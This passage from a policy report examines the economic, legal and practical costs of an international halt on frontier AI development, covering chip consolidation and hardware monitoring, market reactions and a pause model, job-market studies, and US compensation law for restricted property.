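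Monitoring could also expose confidential information, a harm that has no market price. One check in Article VII is to rerun a declared job and see whether the result matches, and for that the technical body would need the model and data the owner used. A bank's data might include its customers' accounts, and a software company's might include unreleased code. The draft would try to keep such information secure. It offers more automated checks and less foreign access to sites that matter for national security, but not to hospitals or banks.

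A hospital with three eight-chip servers would have to choose among three options. It could move them to a declared facility and send patient records there, if the law and its own rules allowed this. It could sell one server to stay within the limit. Or it could give up all its chips and buy the service from a cloud company, as many hospitals already do. Selling a server might be simplest for a hospital that uses its chips only to read scans, but could be a serious loss for one that trains its own models. Small firms would have similar options but less legal help in choosing among them.

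Owners would also depend more on whoever ran the declared facilities. The effect on the whole cloud market would be small. Even if the five largest owners bought every small cluster, their share of the world's capacity would rise by less than three percentage points. But a university that could no longer run its own machine room might have only two or three operators to choose from, especially in a small country. An operator could raise the rent knowing that the university could not move its servers back to campus.

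In June 2026, Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to its two most advanced models. The US Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to offer them to any foreigner. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no right to compensation. Most foreign customers waited until 1 July to get the more widely used model back.

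Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries protect themselves by running open-weight models on their own computers. Consolidating chips in monitored facilities would weaken that protection. The chips could stay in the country, but Article VII allows for switches that the United States and China could use to disable them remotely. An Indian hospital that owns its chips and runs a downloaded model could still lose the use of both because of a dispute over another user of the same building.

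Concentration also makes accidents worse. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre took more than 600 public services offline. But small sites are not always safer. In 2022, a heatwave knocked out both of a London hospital trust's own data centres. A professional operator might have fewer failures, though each would affect more people. Users who could pay for backup capacity at a second site would be better protected than most are now. Scher and colleagues want consolidation partly because it makes chips easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but it would also make them easier for an enemy to disable in wartime.

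### Is the 16-chip line too low?

A critic could argue that a 16-chip cluster is far from dangerous. On the draft's assumptions, it would take about 1,000 years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI used to train Grok 4. A 64-chip cluster would take 250 years, or 25 if better methods cut the computation to a tenth. Since models of Grok 4's size have not yet caused a catastrophe, the limit could be several times higher without much risk.

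By the estimates in the first table, raising the limit to 64 would exempt about 5,000 of the 8,700 small clusters, including the university's. Those 5,000 hold about 0.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The coalition would avoid more than half of the moves and leave very few chips unmonitored.

Scher and colleagues chose the number to match the draft's limits on training. With 64 chips, an owner could pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in six months instead of two years. They also want to make it hard to train one large model across many undeclared clusters. They think the rule would affect few hobbyists, because hardly anyone owns $500,000 worth of AI chips. They concede that clusters below about 100 chips could be hard to find, but they think the limit might eventually have to fall to 8.

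Which side is right depends largely on whether the draft's ban on research into better training methods works. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, then in under six years a run of 10^24 FLOP, which 64 undeclared chips could complete in six months, could match Grok 4. If the ban worked, a 64-chip cluster would remain about as harmless as it is today. The coalition could start with the higher limit and lower it if methods improved, but it would then have to find thousands of unregistered clusters. Requiring owners of 16 to 64 chips to register them, but not move them, would solve that problem with only some paperwork.

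### Could chips monitor themselves?

Chips would not need to move to monitored facilities if they could prove remotely what they were doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run may not answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its data, which would suit a hospital much better than a visit from foreign inspectors.

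Checking a chip's location is easier. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can be at most 100 kilometres from the server. CNAS recommends location checks to help stop smuggling. The coalition could use them to confirm that the university's chips were still on campus, but not to find out whether someone there was training a forbidden model.

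Current chips are not secure enough for either method to satisfy rival governments. An owner can refuse a software update, and a skilled state could probably tamper with the chip. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that chips able to withstand covert attacks by capable states would take two to five years to develop, although weaker protections might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues rely on this estimate, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. They think adding the mechanisms to existing chips could take a further one to two years, while waiting for new chips might take four.

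If a serious effort began at the end of 2026, secure monitoring of existing chips might therefore be possible between 2030 and 2034. That is too late to help with a 120-day deadline, and many of the chips in today's small clusters would be obsolete by then. Monitoring would be more useful for their replacements. A university might have to move or sell its current cluster, but could perhaps install the next one on campus.

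For clusters of fewer than 100 chips, the coalition could instead combine the weaker protections with registration and surprise visits. The owners would avoid most of the cost of moving, and about 99 percent of the world's AI computing capacity would still be in more closely monitored sites. Scher and colleagues would probably object that a determined state could defeat the weaker protections and pool many small clusters for a secret project. Surprise visits would make such a project riskier, but inspectors could not visit 6,000 sites often.

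## What would a halt do to investment, share prices and economic growth?

Monitoring the world's AI chips would cost several billion dollars a year, far less than companies spend on buying them. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*, links to a count from May that put the largest cloud companies' planned AI spending for 2026 at $700 billion. That equals about 2.3 percent of US output, though some of the money goes to sites abroad. Much of this spending depends on investors expecting AI models to keep improving. A halt would end that expectation almost at once, and orders for chips and buildings would soon fall.

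### The size of the build-out

Nvidia receives much of the money. On 17 November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. About 93 percent of the revenue came from data centres. At that rate, data-centre customers pay Nvidia around $430 billion a year.

The cloud companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits, but they now borrow as well. Bank of America estimates that the five largest sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres through 2028, and that builders would have to raise about half of it from outside investors and lenders.

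Economists disagree about how much AI investment adds to US growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth over all of 2025.

Most of the disagreement is about imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio, including $60 million on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million but American output rises by only $40 million. Furman's figure would include the whole $100 million, and it also includes some software unrelated to AI. Hatzius would subtract the servers, and he argues that much of the American investment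 adds to output in Taiwan and South Korea instead.

The figure after subtracting imports is the better measure of a halt's cost, although it can be too low. Nvidia is an American company and keeps more than half of its revenue as profit, so a fall in its sales would reduce American incomes by more than the value of the construction work in Ohio.

Growth depends on the change in spending rather than its level. If the cloud companies spent $700 billion in both 2026 and 2027, their investment would add nothing to growth in 2027. If a halt made them cut spending to $350 billion, and 60 percent of the cut fell on imports and foreign sites, US output would drop by $140 billion, or about 0.5 percent. This would lower growth only in the year of the cut.

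Halving is a guess. The cut could be smaller under the draft agreement, because demand for inference already exceeds supply. It would be much larger under a halt that also stopped AI chip production.

### From cancelled orders to household spending

Chip makers would lose orders first. Builders would then cancel sites they had not started, and the makers of transformers, cooling systems and generators would lose business too. Companies that had borrowed heavily would be in the most danger.

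A company might borrow $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre and rent it to an AI developer for $2.4 billion a year. Running the site would cost $500 million a year, and interest and repayments would take another $1.64 billion, leaving $260 million. If the rent fell by 11 percent, the company could no longer pay its lenders. A new owner could buy the site cheaply and keep it running, so the default itself would destroy little of value. The wider danger is that lenders with large losses might refuse credit to sound businesses, as many banks did in 2008.

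Even without a halt, investors in late 2026 were worried about the cost of AI, the borrowing behind it and the returns, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, was heading for its worst November since 2008. On 4 December, shares in Oracle, one of the more indebted cloud companies, hit their lowest level in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

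Falling share prices would also affect people who have nothing to do with AI, because many Americans hold shares in their pension accounts. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compared American counties with different levels of share ownership and estimated that households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of stock market wealth they lose. At that rate, a $1 trillion loss to households would reduce their spending by about $30 billion a year, including at shops and restaurants.

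### What would soften the fall

Some of the money, power and labour that now goes into AI would be put to other uses. Furman roughly guessed that, without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have let other industries make up about half of the lost growth.

Interest rates would probably fall because AI companies would borrow less and investors would want safer assets. On 4 December, as AI shares fell, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.08 to 5.02 percent, though a weak jobs report that day probably contributed. A larger fall would help home buyers. A 30-year mortgage of $400,000 costs about $260 a month less at 6 percent than at 7 percent.

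The Federal Reserve might not be able to do much to soften the effects of a halt. Oil prices had pushed up inflation, and in early December traders saw a 95 percent chance that the Fed would raise rates that month. After the jobs report, they expected two more increases in 2027 instead of three. The Fed's first response to a halt might likewise be to raise rates less than planned.

Cancelling a one-gigawatt data centre would leave enough power for about 800,000 American homes. Electricity prices would fall only if that power was already available or on its way. If a utility had built a plant for a data centre that never opened, its other customers might have to pay for the plant.

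Construction workers would probably find new jobs fairly quickly in an economy like that of late 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports 7.7 million job openings in October, and 6.9 million people were unemployed in November. Electricians could move from data centres to other projects, such as hospitals, but a town that had counted on a cancelled site might not have other projects. Total employment also fell by 6,000 in November, and James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, saw real encouragement only in construction and manufacturing, which a halt would hit early.

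A halt would probably help firms first through cheaper computing, because owners can switch chips from training to inference without moving workers or power lines.

### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

In September, investors had a chance to react to the idea of a slowdown. Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday the 12th, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. When markets opened on Monday, AI shares fell around the world.

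| Company | Main connection to AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than −6% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −6% |
| Micron and Sandisk | Memory and storage | About −5% |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips | More than −4% |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | AI development and computing | −2% |
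| Amazon | Cloud computing | −1.6% (late morning) |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | −1.2% |
| Meta | AI development and data centres | +1.4% (late morning) |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | +1.6% (late morning) |
| Alphabet | AI development and cloud computing | Almost +2% (late morning) |
| Adobe | Design software | +5.3% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | +5.5% |
| Autodesk | Engineering software | +7.8% |

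Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) gives the figures for Nvidia, SoftBank, SpaceX and the software companies. *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) gives those for AMD, Micron, Sandisk, TSMC and ASML, and reports a larger fall for SoftBank, of 13 percent. Sunil's *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (2026) reports the two Korean companies' losses, as well as falls in the shares of the power-equipment makers Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric.

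The S&P 500 lost only 0.5 percent, and more of its shares rose than fell. Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe had dropped earlier because investors feared that AI products would take their customers, so a slower pace was good news for them. Their gains suggest that investors valued AI companies partly for the business they expected those companies to take from others.

The cloud companies rose for a different reason. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, expects that if progress slowed, cloud companies would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have" (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Their revenue could keep growing while their capital expenditure fell. Luria compares this to Amazon, whose cash flow surged when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic.

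Companies would see the gain in their cash flow before they saw it in their profits. A company that buys $30 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of $5 billion a year. If it stops buying chips, it saves the next $30 billion immediately but keeps recording the old expense until the six years are up. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta closed up 2.79 percent, so the two companies' morning gains probably held.

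When fears of a slowdown hit AI shares again on 20 November, Meta and Microsoft were both down more than 1 percent before the market opened, and Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) notes that they no longer served as havens.

### Why one day reveals little about a halt

Nobody announced a halt on 14 September. Altman wrote that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", and Tiarsmith found no company that had changed its plans. Luria doubted that a slowdown was happening, because no developer had declared a moratorium on training. President Trump rejected the idea the same day. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, other developers would use the time to catch up and would need chips to do it. A halt that bound every developer would prevent them from catching up this way.

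When investors change their estimate of the probability of a loss, the share price moves by roughly the size of the loss multiplied by that change. A price fall alone therefore isn't enough to work out how much more likely investors think a halt has become. If they thought a halt would halve Nvidia's value, a fall of 3.4 percent would mean they had raised their estimate of its probability by about 7 percentage points. If they thought a halt would reduce Nvidia's value by only a tenth, the same fall would mean a rise of 34 points.

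Other news also moved prices that day. Brent crude oil briefly approached $110 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, the ten-year bond yield reached 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years, and traders expected the Fed to raise rates that week. OpenAI had also just postponed its stock market listing, which was bad news for SoftBank in particular.

Moves of this size are also common for chip makers. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) describes a drop around the start of July, when investors moved money from chip makers to software companies. In November, the main index of chip shares rose 14 percent in a day when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, then fell nearly 8 percent the next day. That fall was only the index's fourth-worst day of the year, according to *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026). The three worse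 days include 5 November but not 14 September. On 5 November, AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported a "wipeout" in shares tied to data centres.

Chip shares partly recovered on 15 September, when AMD gained 3.48 percent, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). The September sell-off is good evidence of which companies investors expect a slowdown to hurt, but it is a poor guide to how much those companies would lose in a halt.

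### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, tried to estimate the losses from a real halt. He wanted to protect his investments, which included a large stake in the memory-chip maker Micron, and to predict how much political opposition a halt would face.

In his scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The limit applies to data centres above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI of 2026, which is far looser than the draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP. The model projects AI revenue to 2040 with and without the pause, and then adjusts share prices for the change in expected growth and interest rates. McCluskey's main assumptions are:

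- Companies cut spending on AI training by 90 percent, and some of the spare computing goes to inference because it becomes cheaper.
- AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their unrestricted speed during the pause, and at half that speed afterwards because of continuing regulation.
- Without a pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040.
- Interest rates in 2029 are about 7 percent with the pause and 11 percent without it.
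- Share prices before the pause are reasonable, and investors briefly overreact when it begins.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
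| Other companies in the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

The total falls by $20 trillion at once and is still down $12.7 trillion after a year. More than half of the recovery comes from companies outside AI, which lose 12 percent in the initial panic and regain nearly all of it. McCluskey labels the total the S&P 500, although it includes frontier developers, most of which were private when he wrote.

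The growth assumption makes these losses very large. The highest forecast in the delay calculations above added 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while McCluskey assumes the whole economy grows by 30 percent a year. In his model, AI revenue without a pause would reach $200 trillion in 2040, well above the world's output in 2025. He says he is modelling what investors in 2028 would believe, not what he expects to happen. If investors were less optimistic, AI shares would be worth less before the pause and have less value to lose.

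McCluskey tested how the immediate fall in the S&P 500 would change under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Mildest case | Middle case | Severest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | −22.5% | −27.8% | −31.8% |
| Share of AI's value that needs new training (25%, 50%, 80%) | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
| Speed of progress after the pause (75%, 50%, 30% of unrestricted) | −24.5% | −27.8% | −30.3% |
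| Growth in available computing (40%, 63% falling to 40%, 80% a year) | −24.1% | −27.8% | −30.8% |
| Length of the pause (1, 2, 4 years) | −27.5% | −27.8% | −29.6% |
| How much easy progress remains | −27.1% | −27.8% | −28.4% |

The fall is 18.9 percent with the mildest values for both of the first two assumptions, and 35.9 percent with the most severe. The real uncertainty is wider than this range because the tests don't include a case where growth stays near 2 or 3 percent.

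The model's market losses give a rough idea of the effect on household spending. If American households owned two thirds of the shares, they would lose about $13 trillion at first. If they cut annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $400 billion less a year, or 1.3 percent of current US output. The model's smaller loss after a year would cut spending by about $250 billion, or 0.8 percent. Halving AI investment would remove another 0.5 percent, for a total of 1.3 to 1.8 percent. If other industries made up half of that, growth of 2 percent would slow to a little over 1 percent for a year, and a wave of defaults would slow it further.

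### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

McCluskey's revenue projections suggest why a four-year pause would hurt share prices barely more than a one-year pause. In 2028, the first year of the pause, AI revenue shrinks by 2 percent instead of growing by 63 percent, which leaves it 40 percent lower than it would have been. Revenue then grows by 33 percent in 2029, with the pause still in force, and by 38 percent in 2030, after the pause has ended. On those figures, extending the pause by a year would replace 38 percent growth with 33 percent growth, which would lower later revenue by only about 3 percent.

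Most of the loss also comes long after the pause. Revenue losses through 2040 total about $543 trillion before discounting, with less than $2 trillion of that in 2028 and 2029. If AI revenue returned to its unrestricted growth rates in 2030, it would reach about $100 trillion in 2040, instead of the $26 trillion in McCluskey's projection. So regulation that continues after the pause causes over two fifths of the loss in 2040. The rest comes from growth that the industry lost during the pause and never recovers.

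These results therefore can't be extended to the draft agreement, which might last for decades. AI revenue probably couldn't keep growing by 33 percent a year for long under a halt that kept the 10^24 FLOP ceiling and restricted research on algorithms, so the economic effects could depend heavily on how long the halt lasted.

### An impossible loss of $840 trillion

McCluskey's model also produces an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion. This figure can't be right, because the four AI sectors in the model are worth only $37 trillion before the pause, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

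The figure is 7.5 times the model's estimate of lost AI revenue, which is $111.93 trillion in present value. The model probably multiplies this total by a ratio of share value to sales. Investors apply such ratios to a single year's sales to estimate the value of all future years. The $111.93 trillion already includes every year to 2040, so multiplying it by the ratio would count future years twice.

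A better method would subtract the costs of earning the revenue. At a profit margin of 20 percent, $111.93 trillion in lost revenue would be about $22 trillion in lost profit. That is close to the model's $20 trillion market fall, but the match is partly luck, because the margin is a guess and the model stops at 2040. The mistaken figure does not affect the $20 trillion, which is the sum of the falls in each sector.

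### Lost market value and lost output

Shares are claims on future profits, so their prices can fall while every factory and data centre keeps working. Even a correct estimate of the fall in share prices from a halt would therefore not measure what society would lose.

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year and pay 20 times that, or $200 billion, for its shares. After a halt, they expect only $8 billion a year and, because they are nervous, pay only 15 times that, or $120 billion. Shareholders have lost $80 billion, half from lower expected profits and half from investors' nervousness. They would recover the second half if investors calmed down.

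Some of the lost profits would also be transfers to customers who pay lower prices or to firms that keep clients AI would have taken. The cost to society is larger if nobody produces the better product, because users lose its benefits too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations and nearly all the rest had gone to consumers. A fall in share prices could therefore greatly understate the cost of losing a useful AI system.

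Adding McCluskey's $20 trillion to the GDP lost from delayed AI would count the same loss twice, to the extent that shares fall because of lost future production.

In November 2026, AI shares fell sharply while an index based on a survey of American manufacturers rose to 55.4, where a reading above 50 means expansion. The fall in Nvidia's shares clearly did not stop factories from operating, though one month is too short to show the full effect of lost wealth on spending.

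### The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

The telecommunications bust shows how much damage the end of an investment boom can do over several years. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting the internet to grow faster than it did. When investors lost confidence, the Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and the S&P 500 fell by about half. WorldCom, one of the largest American telephone companies, went bankrupt after an accounting fraud. In 2002 the head of the US telecommunications regulator, Michael Powell, estimated that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value.

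The economy as a whole suffered much less than investors did. The United States had a mild recession in 2001, and output still grew by about 1 percent that year. But unemployment rose from about 4 percent to over 6 percent by mid-2003, so the harm to workers lasted longer than the recession.

Most of the fibre was unused at first, and buyers got it for a fraction of what it had cost. Internet companies later used the cheap capacity to carry video and other services. Data centres could be similarly useful during a halt, and would probably find customers sooner. But their chips would wear out much faster than fibre, so a long period of low demand would waste more of the investment.

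The telecom comparison understates the risk from interest rates. The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, which helped people keep buying homes and cars, but inflation in late 2026 was too high for it to cut rates that fast safely. The comparison overstates the risk from weak demand, because telecom companies had built far more than their customers wanted, whereas a halt would leave the customers for existing AI models in place. A government could also announce a halt in advance and guarantee some loans to sound borrowers. Telecom lenders had no such warning, and many discovered the extent of their losses only when the companies failed.

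## Who would bear the costs, and how were earlier bans paid for?

Most American households would lose much less than the average from a fall in share prices, because the richest tenth own about 90 percent of the shares. McCluskey's model implies that American households would lose roughly $13 trillion at first, of which the other nine tenths would bear around $1.3 trillion, or $11,000 per household on average. People about to retire on their own savings would be hit hardest, since they might have to sell before prices recovered. A retired teacher with a guaranteed state pension would get the same cheque as before, and taxpayers would cover any shortfall in the pension fund.

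| Group | Likely effect of a halt | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders and pension savers | Loss | How much of share prices rests on future models |
| AI researchers and data-centre builders | Loss of work | Demand for their skills elsewhere |
| Taiwan and South Korea | Fewer chip orders | How fast the use of existing models grows |
| Patients waiting for new treatments | Later treatment, or none | Exemptions for medical AI |
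| Experienced office workers | Keep their jobs for longer | Whether existing models can already replace them |
| Young office workers | Little change at first | How many firms have yet to adopt existing models |
| Households near planned data centres | Smaller rises in electricity bills | Who pays for power plants already under construction |

Chip-exporting economies have the most to lose relative to their size. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, and Taiwan's economy grew by more than 7 percent that year, largely because of demand for AI hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without being a party, as it does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would then have a member's duties but no vote on the limits that reduced its chip orders.

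Households near data centres might gain from a halt. PJM runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to one year's capacity charges, the payments that keep power stations available. That is about $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it. A halt would leave existing data centres running, so it would mainly prevent further increases.

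### What has AI done to jobs so far?

The workers who would gain the most from a halt are those whom future AI models would replace. Evidence from existing models gives some idea of who they are.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed American study. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for the same group of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then tracks employment by age.

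Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would have gone from 100 to 110 instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

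Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, but was flat or rising where they use it as an aid.

Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed and think another explanation is more plausible. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries and found that the effect of AI largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because language models can often help with the jobs that people can do from home.

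Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether remote work explained the gap they found, partly using Lambert and Schindler's own data, and the gap remained. It kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against high borrowing costs as the cause. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP records. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

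The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year among 21- to 29-year-olds. Fewer contracts ended as well, and firms that used AI heavily had about the same total employment as other firms. So young people had a harder time finding a first permanent job, while those who already had one tended to stay.

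In Canada, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) used Statistics Canada's monthly household survey from 2015 to 2025 to compare occupations with low exposure to AI, occupations that AI would probably assist, and occupations where it might replace people. Employment grew at similar rates in all three groups after November 2022. Among workers under 30, growth was weak in every group, which points to a cause other than AI. However, the number of programmers under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew. A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

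Researchers at the Bank of Canada studied people searching for work and found more cause for concern. Unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had become less likely to find a job, while workers in those occupations continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate as workers elsewhere. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The two Canadian results are compatible because a drop in hiring affects job seekers at once but takes years to reduce total employment.

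### What would a halt change for workers?

A halt would probably not bring back the missing entry-level jobs. If AI caused the drop in hiring, it did so with models that firms could keep using during a halt, and many firms have hardly started using them. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that companies expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Some of that effect would occur even under a halt, because firms would still have their existing models.

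Experienced workers would benefit more, because existing models have not yet replaced them in noticeable numbers. Most of the unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario depends on models that a halt would forbid. In France, women would make up a large share of those protected. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports that they hold about 63 percent of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs but 49.5 percent of all jobs. But the most exposed occupations are in accounting, administration and secretarial work, where existing models can already do many of the tasks.

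Suppose a better model would replace a 60-year-old accountant next year, and she would have to leave her $80,000 job for one paying $60,000. If she retires at 65, she would lose $20,000 a year for four years. A three-year halt would reduce her total loss from $80,000 to $20,000. A 30-year-old accountant in the same position would also gain $60,000 from the delay, but would still face decades at the lower wage afterwards. In both cases, much of the gain is a transfer from the employer, who keeps paying for work that AI could have done more cheaply.

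Scher and colleagues include mass unemployment among the harms a halt would ease, and think people might support one for that reason even if they don't fear superintelligence. They also suggest that world leaders could require a solution to unemployment before lifting the restrictions. That would help workers, but it could prolong the delay for patients.

### What would poorer countries lose?

Poorer countries own few AI chips and have no frontier developers, so they would lose little investment. They would mainly lose cheap expertise in places with few doctors and teachers, though existing models can already provide some of it. In 2024, a World Bank team ran a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils practised English with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Those offered a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others, a large effect for so short a programme.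 Schools could keep using GPT-4 or a similar model during a halt.

Existing models work less well in many African and Asian languages. Under the draft agreement, a developer could make some improvement without asking permission by training Llama 3.1 405B on about 4 billion tokens of Hausa or Amharic text, if that much text existed. Better reasoning in those languages might require a better model.

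Some poorer countries could gain from a halt. The Philippines had about 1.8 million people working in call centres and other outsourced office jobs in 2024. Better AI would threaten many of those jobs, and Filipinos own few of the companies that would profit from it.

Dollar totals also hide health losses. If a halt delays a treatment and 1,000 Americans die as a result, their deaths add about $10 billion to its cost at the official US value of a life. Analysts who scale that value to national income would count 1,000 deaths in Malawi as roughly a hundredth as much. A world total based on such values could look modest despite many deaths if most of the people who died were poor.

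Poorer members would at least not have to pay for the inspectors. Under Article III of the draft agreement, only members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget, and at first those are the United States and China. If they split the $2.6 billion a year estimated above for inspection evenly, each would pay $1.3 billion a year.

### When must the US government pay?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". If the government physically takes property, it must pay the market value, however good its reasons. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that a federal programme had made growers set aside. The rule would presumably apply to AI chips as well.

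If the government only restricts what owners may do with their property, it usually owes them nothing. Under the test from *Penn Central* (1978), courts weigh how much money the owner lost, how far the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economic value from land normally requires payment. But it added that owners of movable property, which includes chips, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

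Two older cases resemble a ban on training. During the Second World War, the US government closed gold mines so that miners would dig for metals the war effort needed. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government did not have to compensate the owners. In 1977, President Carter stopped commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel because it could help other countries build weapons. The owners of a reprocessing plant in South Carolina sued for compensation, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1988.

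| Government action during a halt | Would it probably have to pay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP | No | Owners can still use their chips for inference |
| Installing cameras and admitting inspectors | No | Courts generally allow reasonable safety inspections |
| Keeping unverified chips switched off for a month | Probably not | The loss is temporary |
| Ordering owners to move chips to a declared facility | Unclear | Owners keep the chips but lose control of where they are |
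| Seizing chips | Yes | It is a physical taking |
| Passing a company's secret code to a competitor | Possibly | The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in 1984 |

Developers could argue that they invested hundreds of billions of dollars while the president urged them on. The government could reply that they knew the risk, citing the warning in Anthropic's prospectus. Even a developer that won would usually get only the market value of what the government took, not the profits it had hoped to make.

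Congress could choose to pay more than the Constitution requires. Compensation would weaken opposition from people who would otherwise spend heavily to block or repeal a halt. Compensating some groups could be cheap. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. Paying 20,000 of them $300,000 each for a year would cost $6 billion.

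Paying investors is harder to justify. They bought shares knowing regulation was possible, and many are rich. A promise to reimburse them would also encourage companies to keep building training clusters as a halt approached, because taxpayers would cover the loss. Congress could limit this by paying only for equipment bought before a fixed date.

### Germany's nuclear exit

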